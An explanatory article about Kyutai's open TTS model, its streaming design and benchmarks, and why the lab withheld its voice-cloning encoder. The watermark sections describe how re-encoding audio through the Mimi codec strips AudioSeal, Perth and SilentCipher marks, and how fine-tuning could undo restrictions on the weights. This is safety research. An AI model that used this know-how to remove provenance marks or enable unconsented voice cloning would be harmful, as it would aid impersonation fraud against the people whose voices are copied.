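# Kyutai TTS: open speech synthesis released without its voice-cloning component

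## From Moshi to a speech synthesizer for the public, 2024 to June 2025

Kyutai TTS 1.6B is a text-to-speech (TTS) model that Kyutai, a nonprofit AI lab in Paris, released for public download on 3 July 2025. The model copies its voice from a ten-second recording, but the lab withheld the component that reads the recording. Kyutai (2025) said it did this to prevent abuse, and it supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead.

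Voice cloning means making a TTS model speak in a particular person's voice from a short recording. In Kyutai's system, a speaker encoder converts the recording into a voice embedding, a set of numbers that describe the voice. The TTS model then uses the embedding and the text to generate speech. According to Kyutai, the speech matches the speaker's intonation and mannerisms, and even the quality of the original recording. Someone who has only the TTS model can use any existing embedding, but ordinarily needs the encoder to make one for a new person. This matters because Kyutai released the TTS model as open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone may download and run. After releasing them, a developer can't recall them or see how people use them.

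### An open-science lab

Three backers founded Kyutai in November 2023: the telecoms group iliad, the shipping group CMA CGM, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its launch press release, Kyutai (2023) put the contributions of iliad and CMA CGM at €100 million each and the total at nearly €300 million. Patel (2023) reported that Schmidt did not disclose the size of his contribution. Scaleway, a subsidiary of iliad, provided the computing power.

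The lab started with six researchers, including Alexandre Défossez, who had worked on audio compression and music generation at Facebook's AI research group, and Neil Zeghidour, who had led a generative audio team at Google DeepMind. Its first project was voice AI. In the founding post, Kyutai (2023) promised to "share models, codes and technical details" for each project and made no exception for parts that people might misuse. The missing encoder of July 2025 looks like a departure from that promise, though not quite the first, since the lab had already kept an earlier speech synthesizer to itself.

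### Moshi

Kyutai built that earlier synthesizer to help train Moshi, a model for spoken conversation. A team of eight developed Moshi in six months, and Kyutai (2024) unveiled it in Paris on 3 July 2024 with a public demo. Kyutai released the weights in September. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) lists Moshi as the first open-source dialogue system of its kind to take in and produce speech in real time.

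In most voice assistants of the time, one program transcribed the user's words, a language model composed a reply, and a TTS program read it aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, objected that the delays in this chain add up to several seconds and that tone of voice is lost once speech becomes text. The chain is also designed for speakers who take strict turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 percent of speaking time. Moshi uses a single model that takes in speech and produces speech.

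Language models work on discrete tokens, so Kyutai's audio codec, Mimi, converts sound into tokens and back. It splits audio into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 frames a second, and represents each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Each token carries 11 bits, so a second of speech takes 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits.

The first of the eight tokens, the semantic token, mostly captures which speech sounds occur, because the team trained it to imitate the output of WavLM, an existing speech-analysis network. The other seven, the acoustic tokens, carry finer detail. Each encodes the error left by the acoustic tokens before it, a technique called residual vector quantization. In an earlier design, all eight tokens formed a single chain of this kind, and putting linguistic content into the first token hurt the sound. Taking the semantic token out of the chain raised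 listeners' ratings from 57.8 to 64.0 out of 100, but errors in telling apart near-identical sounds, such as "beg" and "bag", rose from 6.5 to 8.1 percent.

Changing the training objective produced a larger gain. Défossez and colleagues stopped penalizing Mimi for departing from the original waveform and trained it only against a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructed audio from real audio. Listeners rated this version 81.0, compared with 58.8 for a version trained with the usual mix of objectives and 90.6 for the original recordings. Standard automatic quality scores did not reflect the improvement, and one of them fell sharply. Mimi preserves what listeners notice and discards much of the rest, including inaudible watermarks. The removal of watermarks became a consideration in 2025.

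Moshi handles 17 tokens per frame in parallel streams: eight for the user's audio, eight for the system's own audio, and one for the text of what the system is saying. Because the user's stream never stops, the model can produce speech while it receives speech, and no separate program has to decide whose turn it is.

Putting all these tokens into one long sequence would be slow. A single audio stream alone would need 100 prediction steps for each second of sound, or 30,000 for five minutes. Kyutai divided the work between two networks. The large one, the Temporal Transformer, runs once per frame. It started out as Helium, the lab's own text language model with 7 billion parameters, and it condenses all the frames so far into a single vector. The small one, the Depth Transformer, then fills in the audio tokens of the new frame one after another. If Vₛ stands for all the tokens of frame s,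 and Vₛₖ for the k-th of them, the procedure is:

zₛ = Temporal(V₀, …, Vₛ₋₁)

Vₛₖ ~ Depth(zₛ, Vₛ₁, …, Vₛ₍ₖ₋₁₎)

Each frame begins with the text token, which comes directly from zₛ, followed by the semantic token and then the acoustic tokens. The lab calls this use of text to guide the sound Inner Monologue. It raised Moshi's score on Llama Questions, a set of spoken questions, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent correct.

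Moshi's theoretical minimum latency is 160 milliseconds, because one frame lasts 80 milliseconds and the acoustic tokens trail the semantic token by one more frame. The team reported 200 milliseconds in practice. People in conversation take 230 milliseconds on average to respond, according to a measurement across ten languages cited by Défossez and colleagues.

### The synthesizer behind Moshi's voice

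Pre-training on 7 million hours of audio, most of it English speech, taught Moshi to produce speech but not to behave as an assistant. Existing instruction datasets were of little help because they consist of written text, with web addresses and bullet points that people wouldn't say aloud, so the team decided to generate its own conversations.

Helium generated the scripts after further training on an instruction dataset and on transcripts of real conversations. Given a few paragraphs from Wikipedia or Stack Exchange, it wrote a two-sentence summary of a possible discussion, then expanded the summary into a full transcript with short turns and interjections. Other scripts covered particular situations, in which the user asked Moshi to talk like a pirate, garbled a name so that Moshi had to ask again, asserted something false, or made an unethical request that Moshi refused.

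An internal TTS model then turned the scripts into more than 20,000 hours of two-sided audio. The model shared Moshi's pre-training and differed mainly in that its text ran two seconds ahead of the audio, so the text determined what the voice said. Kyutai later named this method delayed streams modeling. The team fine-tuned the model on 170 hours of natural and scripted conversations, with each speaker on a separate channel. The team did not train Moshi itself on these recordings.

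Kyutai first needed a synthesizer that could take on a chosen voice when it trained Moshi. An actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, and the team conditioned the TTS model on that voice for Moshi's side of every conversation. They gave the user's side a random voice in each one. From these examples, Moshi learned to keep the same voice whoever was talking to it.

Défossez and colleagues treated this as a safety matter, since a speech-to-speech model might start to mimic the person it is talking to. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, then used a speaker-recognition network to compare each of Moshi's later segments with the opening segment of both voices. Moshi's voice was closer to its own opening in 10,249 cases (98.7 percent) and to the other speaker's in 133. The result did not worsen as conversations went on. However,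 the test only shows which of the two voices Moshi's was closer to, and it measures how the model behaves when nobody is trying to change it. When discussing a related risk, that the model could repeat memorized training audio, the same researchers warned that others might override the effect of fine-tuning. That warning seems to apply to the voice too, because anyone with the weights can train them further.

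The internal model was a respectable speech synthesizer by 2024 standards. On short passages of read English, it had a word error rate (the share of words that differ from the text when a speech recognizer transcribes the audio) of 4.7 percent. Microsoft's Vall-E had 5.9 percent and NaturalSpeech 3 had 1.81, but both needed the whole text in advance, while Kyutai's model looked only two seconds ahead. Défossez and colleagues left a thorough evaluation for later.

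In 2024, Kyutai released Moshi and Mimi but kept this speech synthesizer as an internal tool. Moshi came with two fixed voices, the male Moshiko and the female Moshika, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page traces the lab's later public TTS models back to the internal synthesizer.

### Unmute and the return to separate parts

In May 2025 Kyutai presented Unmute, a chain of separate models of the kind that the Moshi paper had criticized. A speech-to-text model transcribes the user's speech, a text language model of the developer's choice composes the answer, and a TTS model speaks it.

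The reason, according to Kyutai's *Unmute* (2025) announcement, was that Moshi lagged behind text models in reasoning, in learning from examples in a prompt, and in function calling, which means triggering outside tools such as a news search. Moshi did have lower latency and sounded more natural. Results in the Moshi paper support this account of its weaknesses. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Helium answered 56.4 percent correctly in writing, while Moshi, which was built from Helium, answered 22.8 percent correctly aloud. Défossez and colleagues attributed part of that gap to long or unusually structured questions, which differed from the casual speech in Moshi's fine-tuning data. The drop was much smaller on MMLU, a broad exam in text form, where Helium scored 54.3 and Moshi 49.7.

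Zeghidour was blunter in an interview for Coval's *The Future of Speech-to-Speech AI* (2026). He said that a speech model ends up "much dumber than the original text model you started from" and that "we don't know why exactly". One possible reason is that recorded speech is mostly everyday talk, with no spoken counterpart to Wikipedia. Another is that a model wastes capacity on reproducing echo and background noise. He also gave practical reasons for the chain. A developer can swap in a better language model as soon as it is released, and can filter text far more easily than sound.

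Unmute avoids some of the delay usual in such chains. Its TTS model begins to speak before the language model has finished the answer, and total latency stays below a second. But Kyutai acknowledges on the *Unmute* project page that the language model still has no access to emotion, emphasis or hesitation, because it receives only text. The lab continued to describe end-to-end speech models as the future.

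Kyutai has continued to build on Moshi. Its 2026 releases include MoshiRAG, which lets Moshi use a text language model for help with hard questions, and a method for making models like Moshi more interactive through reinforcement learning. Hibiki-Zero, a live speech translator, also builds on Moshi's parallel streams. Outside the lab, *RetroThinker*, a September 2026 paper on reasoning in speech models, describes Moshi's design as background to its own method. In early 2026, however, chains of separate models were still the standard in commercial products, according to Zeghidour, who by then also ran Gradium, a company spun off from Kyutai. MoshiRAG's use of a text model brings the two approaches somewhat closer together.

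Moshi had needed a synthesizer only during training, but Unmute needs one every time it speaks, and users were to choose the voice by supplying a ten-second sample. Releasing Unmute in full would have meant releasing a voice-cloning tool. In its May announcement, Kyutai promised to open-source everything within weeks, but also said that access to the voice cloning model would come "in a controlled way". In a press release a few days later, Kyutai (2025) pledged to share Unmute's technology as it had with all its previous projects, and did not mention the restriction.

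Kyutai released the speech-to-text part first, on 19 June 2025, without any such restriction. It included two models. The smaller one handles English and French and transcribes words half a second after the user says them. The larger one is more accurate but handles only English and has a delay of 2.5 seconds. Kyutai reported that the system could transcribe 400 live audio streams at once on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

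The smaller model also estimates whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing, so Unmute does not have to wait a fixed time after every silence. Once the model detects the end of a turn, the server processes the last half second of audio at about four times normal speed, which cuts the user's wait from 500 milliseconds to roughly 125.

In the release post, published two weeks before the TTS model came out, Kyutai said it expected the model and the rest of Unmute to follow "within a week or two". It also asked readers for anonymous recordings of their voices, as a starting set for the catalogue it was preparing to ship with the model.

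## The July 2025 model: how it speaks and how it scored

Kyutai released the TTS model with the rest of Unmute and explained the method in a paper in September 2025. The TTS model has to accept text a few words at a time because Unmute starts speaking before its language model has finished an answer.

Most TTS systems built on language models can't do that, because they train on a text followed by its audio and so need the whole text before they produce any audio. Other systems learn when to read more input and when to produce output, but each request then follows its own schedule, which makes it hard for one processor to serve many requests together. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by fixing the timing in the training data. Its method, delayed streams modeling, runs text and audio side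 by side, as Moshi did, and delays one of them.

### Text and audio on one clock

Both streams share a grid of 12.5 steps a second, the frame rate of the Mimi codec. Audio fills every step. Text has fewer tokens than that, so padding fills the gaps. To build the training data, the team ran a speech recognizer that reports when each word begins. A word that begins s seconds into a recording belongs to step

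i = floor(12.5 × s)

The text stream has a WORD marker at the step where a word begins, the word's tokens at the steps that follow, and a PAD token at every other step. If a word begins 2 seconds into the recording, its marker is at step 25 and its first token at step 26.

The audio stream starts 16 steps late, which is 16 / 12.5 = 1.28 seconds. When the model produces the sound of a word, it has therefore already received the text for the next 1.28 seconds of speech. If X is the text, Y the audio and τ the delay in steps, the model estimates

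P(Yₜ | X₁, …, Xₙ, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁), where n = t + τ

This is the probability of each possible audio frame at step t, given the text up to step t + τ and all earlier audio.

Zeghidour and colleagues explain the need for a delay with a small example. Each Xₜ is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and Yₜ is the XOR of Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. With no delay, the model has to produce Y₁ when it has only X₁, so it can only guess, and half of its guesses will contradict the next input. A delay of one step removes the problem. Similar cases occur in speech. For example, the word "read" has two pronunciations, and the right one often depends on the words after it.

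A longer delay gives the model more context but makes it slower to respond. If the delay is as long as the whole text, the model needs all the text in advance, like ordinary text-to-speech. Delaying the text instead of the audio produces a speech recognizer, which is how Kyutai built the speech-to-text half of Unmute.

Later work by others supports the decision to align text and audio in time. *Uni-Stream* (2026) adapted an existing TTS model, VibeVoice-1.5B, in two ways. One version mixed text and audio tokens in a fixed ratio and had a word error rate (WER) of 7.67 percent. The other followed the actual timing of the words and had a WER of 3.54 percent. Both versions put text and audio into a single sequence, so the result is little evidence for or against Kyutai's use of parallel streams.

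### Choosing when each word begins

In training, the recordings supply the timing. A new sentence has no timing, so the model has to generate it. It does this through an extra output, the action stream, which predicts at each step whether a new word should begin. The paper's example is "Hello, world". The tokenizer turns "Hello," into tokens 5468 and 261, and "world" into token 896. The process then runs as follows:

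1. The text input is PAD until the action stream outputs WORD.
2. The software feeds in the WORD marker and then 5468 and 261, one token per step. It allows no further WORD output until it has finished.
3. The input returns to PAD. The number of PAD steps depends on how long the word takes to say and whether a pause follows.
4. The action stream outputs WORD again, and the software feeds in the marker and 896.
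5. Once the delay has passed, the model also produces a frame of audio at every step.

A WORD output schedules a word whose sound comes 1.28 seconds later, because the audio trails the text by 16 steps. Kyutai simplified this on its launch page, describing the output as a signal that the model has finished pronouncing the current word. The output also provides a timestamp for each word, which Unmute uses to work out how much of an answer the user heard before interrupting.

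The delay gives the audio some context, but it doesn't help the action stream, which would have to place the next word without information about it. Kyutai therefore added a lookahead stream, a second text input that runs ahead of the first. With a lookahead of one word, the lookahead stream would carry "896" while the main stream carried "Hello,". The released model has a lookahead of two words.

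To measure the benefit of the lookahead stream, Zeghidour and colleagues trained a version without it. Its English WER was 3.51 percent, compared with 1.60 for the full model. In French the difference was much smaller, 3.25 against 3.02 percent. They also tested the full model with a fixed number of PAD tokens between words, ignoring its action stream. English WER rose to between 2.32 and 2.86 percent, depending on the spacing, a smaller increase than removing the lookahead caused.

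Special tokens in the text stream mark where the speaker changes, so a user can generate a two-person dialogue from a script in one pass.

### Why the listener doesn't wait 1.28 seconds

The delay of 1.28 seconds is a distance between the streams, and the computer can cover it much faster than real time. During the first steps there is no audio to produce, so only the large network, the backbone, has to run. Zeghidour and colleagues put this at 5 milliseconds a step. The smaller network that fills in the audio tokens takes another 25 milliseconds, but it starts only when the delay is over. Their formula for the time to the first sound, with b and q standing for these two durations, is

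latency = (τ − 1) × b + 3 × (b + q)

The last term covers three full steps, because the finer audio tokens trail the first token of each frame by two steps. With a delay of 16 steps, this gives

15 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 75 + 90 = 165 milliseconds

This is a calculation from rounded step times. The paper reports 150 milliseconds for a single request, and the launch page gives 220 milliseconds from the first text token to the first piece of audio. The delay may partly explain the difference, because the paper describes it inconsistently. It equates 16 steps with 1.28 seconds in one place and 1.6 seconds in another, and its latency appendix uses 25 steps, or 2 seconds. The formula gives 210 milliseconds for 25 steps, close to the launch page's figure. The model card gives 16 steps and 1.28 seconds, which agrees with the frame rate.

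The formula counts only computing time and assumes the text is already available. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 1.28 seconds of speech contains about three words, and the lookahead needs two more. If the language model is slow to write those first five or so words, the user also has to wait for them.

The fixed grid helps most when many people use the model at once. Every request needs the same operations at every step, so a processor can batch the requests. When a new request arrives while others are mid-sentence, the server runs two backbone-only steps for every full step. This moves the new request quickly through its silent phase while the others continue to receive audio.

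On one Nvidia H100 processor, the results were:

| Requests at once | Time to first audio | Speed of each request | Total audio per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 ms | 3.2 × real time | 3.2 s |
| 32 | 380 ms | 2.4 × real time | 76.8 s |
| 64 | 403 ms | 2.1 × real time | 137.3 s |

Doubling the load from 32 to 64 requests added only 23 milliseconds to the wait. The four open models in the comparison, running one request at a time, produced between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds of audio per second. Two of them, Dia and Orpheus, were too slow for live use on this measure. Unmute ran on a cheaper processor, the L40S, where Kyutai reported 32 simultaneous streams with a latency of 350 milliseconds.

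### Size and training

Despite its name, Kyutai TTS 1.6B has 1.8 billion parameters, as Kyutai acknowledges on the model card. About 1 billion of them are in the backbone. The model represents each frame of sound with 32 Mimi tokens, up from eight in Moshi, which raises the data rate from 1,100 to 4,400 bits a second. Users can generate fewer tokens per frame if they prefer speed to sound quality.

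Kyutai trained the model on 2.5 million hours of publicly available audio in English and French, using 32 H100 processors. The transcripts and word timings came from whisper-timestamped, a tool built on OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, so the model learned from any mistakes the recognizer made. Zeghidour and colleagues list the need for aligned data as a limitation of the method, since few carefully transcribed datasets include word timings. The paper and the model card give different figures for some training details, such as the length of the audio clips (150 or 120 seconds) and the number of updates in a short final stage (2,400 or 24,000).

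The weights have a CC-BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use as long as the user credits Kyutai.

### Word errors and listeners' ratings

Kyutai tested the model twice against the same six competitors, two commercial models from ElevenLabs and four open ones (Chatterbox, Dia, CSM and Orpheus). The launch test used 15 news articles in each language. The open competitors read them sentence by sentence, because they did best that way.

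The paper's test was much larger, with 123 news articles as monologues and about 110 dialogues in each language. A language model wrote the dialogues, some about daily life, some about technical subjects and some full of numbers. The team ran the ElevenLabs models on only a small part of this set because of the cost.

To judge sound quality, paid listeners heard every model's version of a script and rated each version from 1 to 100 on clarity, balance, richness and naturalness. For each language, they heard the first and last 30 seconds of 15 monologues and nine dialogues, and rated 800 sets of clips.

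| Model | WER at launch, English / French (%) | WER in paper, English / French (%) | Listener rating, English / French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS | 2.82 / 3.29 | 1.72 / 2.96 | 54.8 / 62.5 |
| Chatterbox | 5.47 / – | 1.95 / – | 67.7 / – |
| Dia | 4.16 / 14.69 | 2.79 / 14.20 | 43.6 / 24.9 |
| CSM | 5.47 / – | 3.82 / – | 39.6 / – |
| Orpheus | 4.66 / – | 3.51 / – | 27.1 / – |
| ElevenLabs Flash | 4.05 / 4.64 | 2.59 / 4.51 (subset) | 65.0 / 61.5 |
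| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 3.1 / 2.75 | 2.01 / 2.93 (subset) | 59.7 / 66.4 |

On the subset that the ElevenLabs models were tested on, Kyutai TTS had a WER of 2.35 percent in English and 2.78 percent in French. These figures can be compared with the ElevenLabs results.

The launch page announced that Kyutai TTS "sets the new state of the art in text-to-speech". The release post claimed this only for English WER and for similarity to the reference voice in French. The launch test supports the claim about English WER, but 15 articles are too few to rank models this close. Chatterbox's WER fell from 5.47 percent in the launch test to 2.47 on the paper's 123 English monologues, just behind Kyutai's 2.29. On the subset with ElevenLabs, the top two swapped places in both languages, putting Multilingual v2 ahead in English and Kyutai ahead in French. The English result came from the dialogues,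 where Multilingual v2 had a WER of 0.91 percent and Kyutai TTS 1.76.

Zeghidour and colleagues write that their model has the lowest WER for monologues and dialogues in every language. Their results support this claim for the comparison with open models, but not for the comparison with ElevenLabs. Kyutai ran all of these tests itself, but it published the texts and evaluation code so that others can repeat them.

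The listener ratings give less support to a general claim that the model is state of the art. In English, Kyutai TTS came fourth of seven, almost 13 points behind Chatterbox. In French it came second, but only one point ahead of ElevenLabs Flash, a difference within the margin of error. Kyutai notes that each model kept its own audio sampling rate, and that ElevenLabs's higher rate of 44.1 kilohertz may have helped it. Kyutai TTS's strongest results are for throughput and long texts. In Kyutai's comparison, it was the only model that could generate every script from beginning to end in one pass.

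### Other models that stream text

Other TTS systems accepted text as a stream before Kyutai's, although Kyutai also called its model the first to do so. *VoXtream* (Torgashov, Henter and Skantze, 2025) lists several, including CosyVoice 2 from 2024, which has open weights and can clone voices. Two months before Kyutai's release, *SpeakStream* (Bai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) described a text-streaming model from Apple that began to speak after 45 milliseconds on a Mac mini. That system was much narrower, however, because it was trained on a single speaker.

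*VoXtream2* (Torgashov, Henter and Skantze, 2026), from the Swedish group behind VoXtream, contains the best outside test of Kyutai's method. It compares the group's new model with several others, including a smaller Kyutai model with 750 million parameters. Kyutai trained that model on 88,000 hours of public data so that other researchers could reproduce the work. The results are therefore evidence about delayed streams modeling but don't directly measure the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

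The Kyutai model took 277 milliseconds to produce its first audio when it ran on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and received text word by word. CosyVoice 2 took 837 milliseconds and VoXtream2 took 74. Torgashov and colleagues say Kyutai starts later than VoXtream2 because it waits to collect text. VoXtream2 can begin after three phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words.

On one set of read English, Kyutai TTS had the lowest word error rate of the seven models tested, 1.63 percent against 2.12 for VoXtream2. On a second set the two were nearly equal, at 1.34 and 1.32. Listeners rated the Kyutai model 60.5 out of 100 for naturalness and VoXtream2 68.8, but VoXtream2 scored only 60.2 when the researchers didn't first clean up the recording that supplied the voice. Real human speech, with its background noise, scored 56.7, below every synthetic voice. Torgashov and colleagues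 conclude that listeners mostly responded to audio quality. This may also explain part of the low English rating in Kyutai's own study, since Kyutai TTS reproduces the recording quality of its reference sample.

Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in January 2026, is closer in size to Kyutai TTS. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the version with 1.7 billion parameters produces its first audio in 101 milliseconds. It supports ten languages, compared with Kyutai's two, and can generate more than ten minutes of continuous speech, so Kyutai is no longer alone in offering long-form speech. Its fastest version uses a codec that follows Mimi's design and runs at the same 12.5 frames a second.

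Kyutai TTS may still have an advantage under heavy load. With six simultaneous requests, Qwen3-TTS took 333 milliseconds to produce its first audio, and its reported speeds work out to about 13 seconds of audio per second of computing. Kyutai TTS produced almost 77 seconds of audio per second with 32 requests. The comparison is rough because the Qwen team didn't name its processor or report results for more than six requests.

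Newer models have reduced delays further. The model in the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) alternates one text token with one step of audio, so speech can start after a single token. In the tests for *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026), a 977-million-parameter model took 9.6 milliseconds to produce each frame, while Qwen3-TTS took 20.3 on the same processor. Long speech has also become easier to add. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) extended VoXtream2 to long texts without retraining it.

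By late 2026, Kyutai TTS no longer led in response time, but other researchers were still using its method. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) applies it to speech recognition. *StreamTN* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws on it for a model that spells out numbers and formulas in Chinese text while a language model is still generating it, so that a TTS model can read them aloud.

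## Why Kyutai withheld the speaker encoder

Kyutai could publish a working TTS model without voice cloning because the speaker encoder is a separate network.

### From a ten-second clip to a voice

The speaker encoder began as a copy of Mimi's encoder. Zeghidour and colleagues froze the copy's convolutional layers, which process the raw sound, and trained its Transformer layers together with the TTS model. During training, the ten-second sample always came from outside the passage the model had to reproduce. The encoder therefore couldn't pass on the passage and had to capture what stays the same when a person says different things.

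The model takes embeddings for up to five speakers. If a training passage contained more than five, the software picked five at random, and if it contained fewer, learned filler values took the empty places. The model's backbone can access the embeddings through cross-attention at every step of generation. For a dialogue, the user supplies two embeddings.

Kyutai published the TTS weights, the server software, the evaluation code and embeddings for hundreds of voices. Mimi's original encoder is also public, but it lacks the extra training and can't replace the one Kyutai kept. Kyutai's voice repository includes a command for computing new embeddings, in a section reserved for the lab's own developers.

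### Making the model depend on its embeddings

Kyutai had also trained the model to work without a voice embedding, which could have undermined the restriction. In training, the team left out the embedding 20 percent of the time and, independently, the text 20 percent of the time. This prepared the model for classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a generative model follow its inputs more closely.

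At each step, the model gives every possible audio token a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. With guidance, the model runs twice, once with the text and voice embedding and once without them. The software then combines the two results:

l = l₀ + α × (l₁ − l₀)

Here l₀ is a token's logit without text or voice, l₁ is its logit with both, and α is the guidance strength. If α is 1, the result is l₁. A higher value exaggerates the difference that the text and voice make. Kyutai normally set α to 2.

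Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B:

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text or voice | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| With both | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Guided, α = 2 | 1 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 3.0 | 2 + 2 × (1.5 − 2) = 1.0 | 88% |

The text and voice favour A, and guidance makes the model much more likely to choose it.

The formula needs a model that can run without an embedding, but Zeghidour and colleagues wanted the public model to work only with embeddings from their own encoder, "for safety reasons". They resolved the conflict through distillation, a short extra training stage in which the model learned to produce the guided result in a single run. The user chooses one of seven values of α between 1 and 4, which the model receives as an additional input.

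On the model card, Kyutai gives speed as the reason for the distillation, since the server no longer has to process everything twice. Both reasons can be true, but the paper contains no test of how the distilled model behaves without a proper embedding, so it's hard to judge how strong this barrier is. The Moshi paper's warning that others might override the effect of fine-tuning applies here too.

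### Consent, fraud and watermarks

Kyutai said on the launch page that it withheld the encoder "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". The paper also cites the risk of "fraudulent impersonation". According to Zeghidour and colleagues, public access to voice cloning requires proper terms of use, voice verification and watermarks that are hard to remove, but they considered these safeguards too weak, especially for open models. A company that offers cloning through its own website can check each request, but people who run a downloaded model themselves can skip the checks.

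Kyutai published tests of only one of the three safeguards, watermarks, which are inaudible signals that software can later detect. According to the Kyutai model card, watermarks were left out because users of an open model can easily turn them off and because passing the audio through Mimi removes them.

The lab had found the second problem in 2024, when it tested AudioSeal on Moshi's speech. Kyutai's Alexandre Défossez co-wrote *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), which introduced AudioSeal. On ten-second clips, watermarked audio had an average detection score of 0.9999. After one pass through Mimi, the score fell to 0.0805, slightly below the 0.0855 for unwatermarked audio.

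Défossez and colleagues then tried to build a watermark into the generation process. Such methods, first developed for text, slightly bias the model's choice of tokens so that a detector can later find the pattern. With speech, the detector has to recover the tokens from the audio, and Mimi often returns different ones. After decoding and re-encoding, the first token of each frame was unchanged 77 percent of the time and the seventh only 26 percent. Shifting the audio by 40 milliseconds reduced the first token's rate to 48 percent. The team called the attempt a negative result.

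For the 2025 paper, Kyutai tested three watermarks on synthetic speech, again with one pass through Mimi:

| Watermark | Detected before Mimi | Detected after Mimi |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100% | 45.2% |
| Perth | 100% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 82.3% | 0% |

Zeghidour and colleagues give two reasons why the Mimi codec can remove these watermarks. The developers trained the watermarks before Mimi existed, so they couldn't prepare for it. Mimi's training objective also lets it rebuild the sound without the mark.

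The model card goes too far in saying that Mimi removes every watermark used by existing TTS systems, because AudioSeal was still detectable almost half the time. The 2025 test used 32 tokens per frame, four times as many as Moshi uses, which may be why more of the mark survived. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested Mimi at Moshi's lower data rate and detected AudioSeal in only 1.3 percent of clips. That is no better than chance, since the test's threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of unmarked clips.

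### Watermarks that survive a codec

Juvela's experiments also support Kyutai's first explanation. A watermark trained to withstand Mimi survived it in 96.7 percent of clips, but survived SNAC, another low-bitrate codec, in only 2.3 percent. Training against both codecs raised the rate for SNAC to 80.0 percent and lowered it for Mimi to 83.6 percent. This second watermark also survived NanoCodec, which was not used in training, in 77.2 percent of clips. But detection fell to 21.9 percent when the audio went through three randomly chosen codecs in a row, so a determined person could still remove the mark.

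Most watermarks alter the waveform or the spectrogram, and *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason codecs destroy them. Several groups now place the mark in a codec's internal representation of the sound instead. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) put it in the tokens of the SpeechTokenizer codec. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) put it in the continuous values inside EnCodec. Both groups report better resistance to codecs.

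Marking the generation process has also become more practical. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports strong detection of marked Moshi speech with very few false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) marks only the first four of Moshi's eight audio streams and compares this method with WMAR, an earlier method that fine-tunes Mimi so that more tokens survive re-encoding. Défossez and colleagues had suggested both ideas, marking the more stable tokens and making the codec more consistent, when their own attempt failed.

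Even with these advances, users can still turn off a watermark in software they control. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024) proposes marking the training data instead, so that the model itself learns to produce marked audio and there is no separate step to disable. Detection stayed above 75 percent after further fine-tuning, with one false alarm per thousand clips. Kyutai knew of this method, since the Moshi paper describes it as promising. Using it for Kyutai TTS would have meant marking the audio before the main training run, and the mark might still not have survived Mimi.

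### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty applies even to providers that charge nothing. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50.

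The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Kyutai TTS and Unmute both date from 2025. Unmute easily fits the definition of a system because it is a complete application, but it is less clear how the rule applies to model weights that someone else builds into a product. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that gives providers practical steps for compliance.

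Kyutai had treated withholding the encoder as a substitute for a watermark, but that doesn't satisfy this duty, because the law requires marking for synthetic speech in any voice, including the ready-made ones. The law doesn't require providers to withhold cloning.

### How much the restriction could prevent

The effect of the restriction depends on what people could already do with other models. Kyutai measured this with speaker similarity, an automatic score of how closely the generated speech matches the reference voice. All four open competitors could clone a voice from a recording. The paper gives these scores, in percent:

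| Model | English monologues | English dialogues | French monologues | French dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS, short pieces | 84.13 | 77.67 | 84.29 | 76.63 |
| Kyutai TTS, whole script | 78.87 | 74.06 | 78.72 | 73.21 |
| CSM | 83.05 | 65.83 | – | – |
| Chatterbox | 70.51 | 63.32 | – | – |
| Dia | 67.93 | 57.03 | 59.85 | 50.13 |
| Orpheus | 40.92 | 36.80 | – | – |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 (subset) | 57.44 | 55.36 | 63.79 | 60.40 |
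| ElevenLabs Flash (subset) | 48.30 | 45.39 | 53.13 | 53.97 |

For a single English voice, withholding the encoder made very little difference, because CSM performed about as well as Kyutai TTS. Kyutai TTS scored about one point higher than CSM when it generated the text in short pieces, but lower when it generated the whole script at once. This also explains why CSM scored 82.5 and Kyutai TTS 77.1 in the launch test, where only CSM worked sentence by sentence. Kyutai TTS's clear advantage in English was in dialogues, which is less relevant to fraudulent voice messages because they need only one voice.

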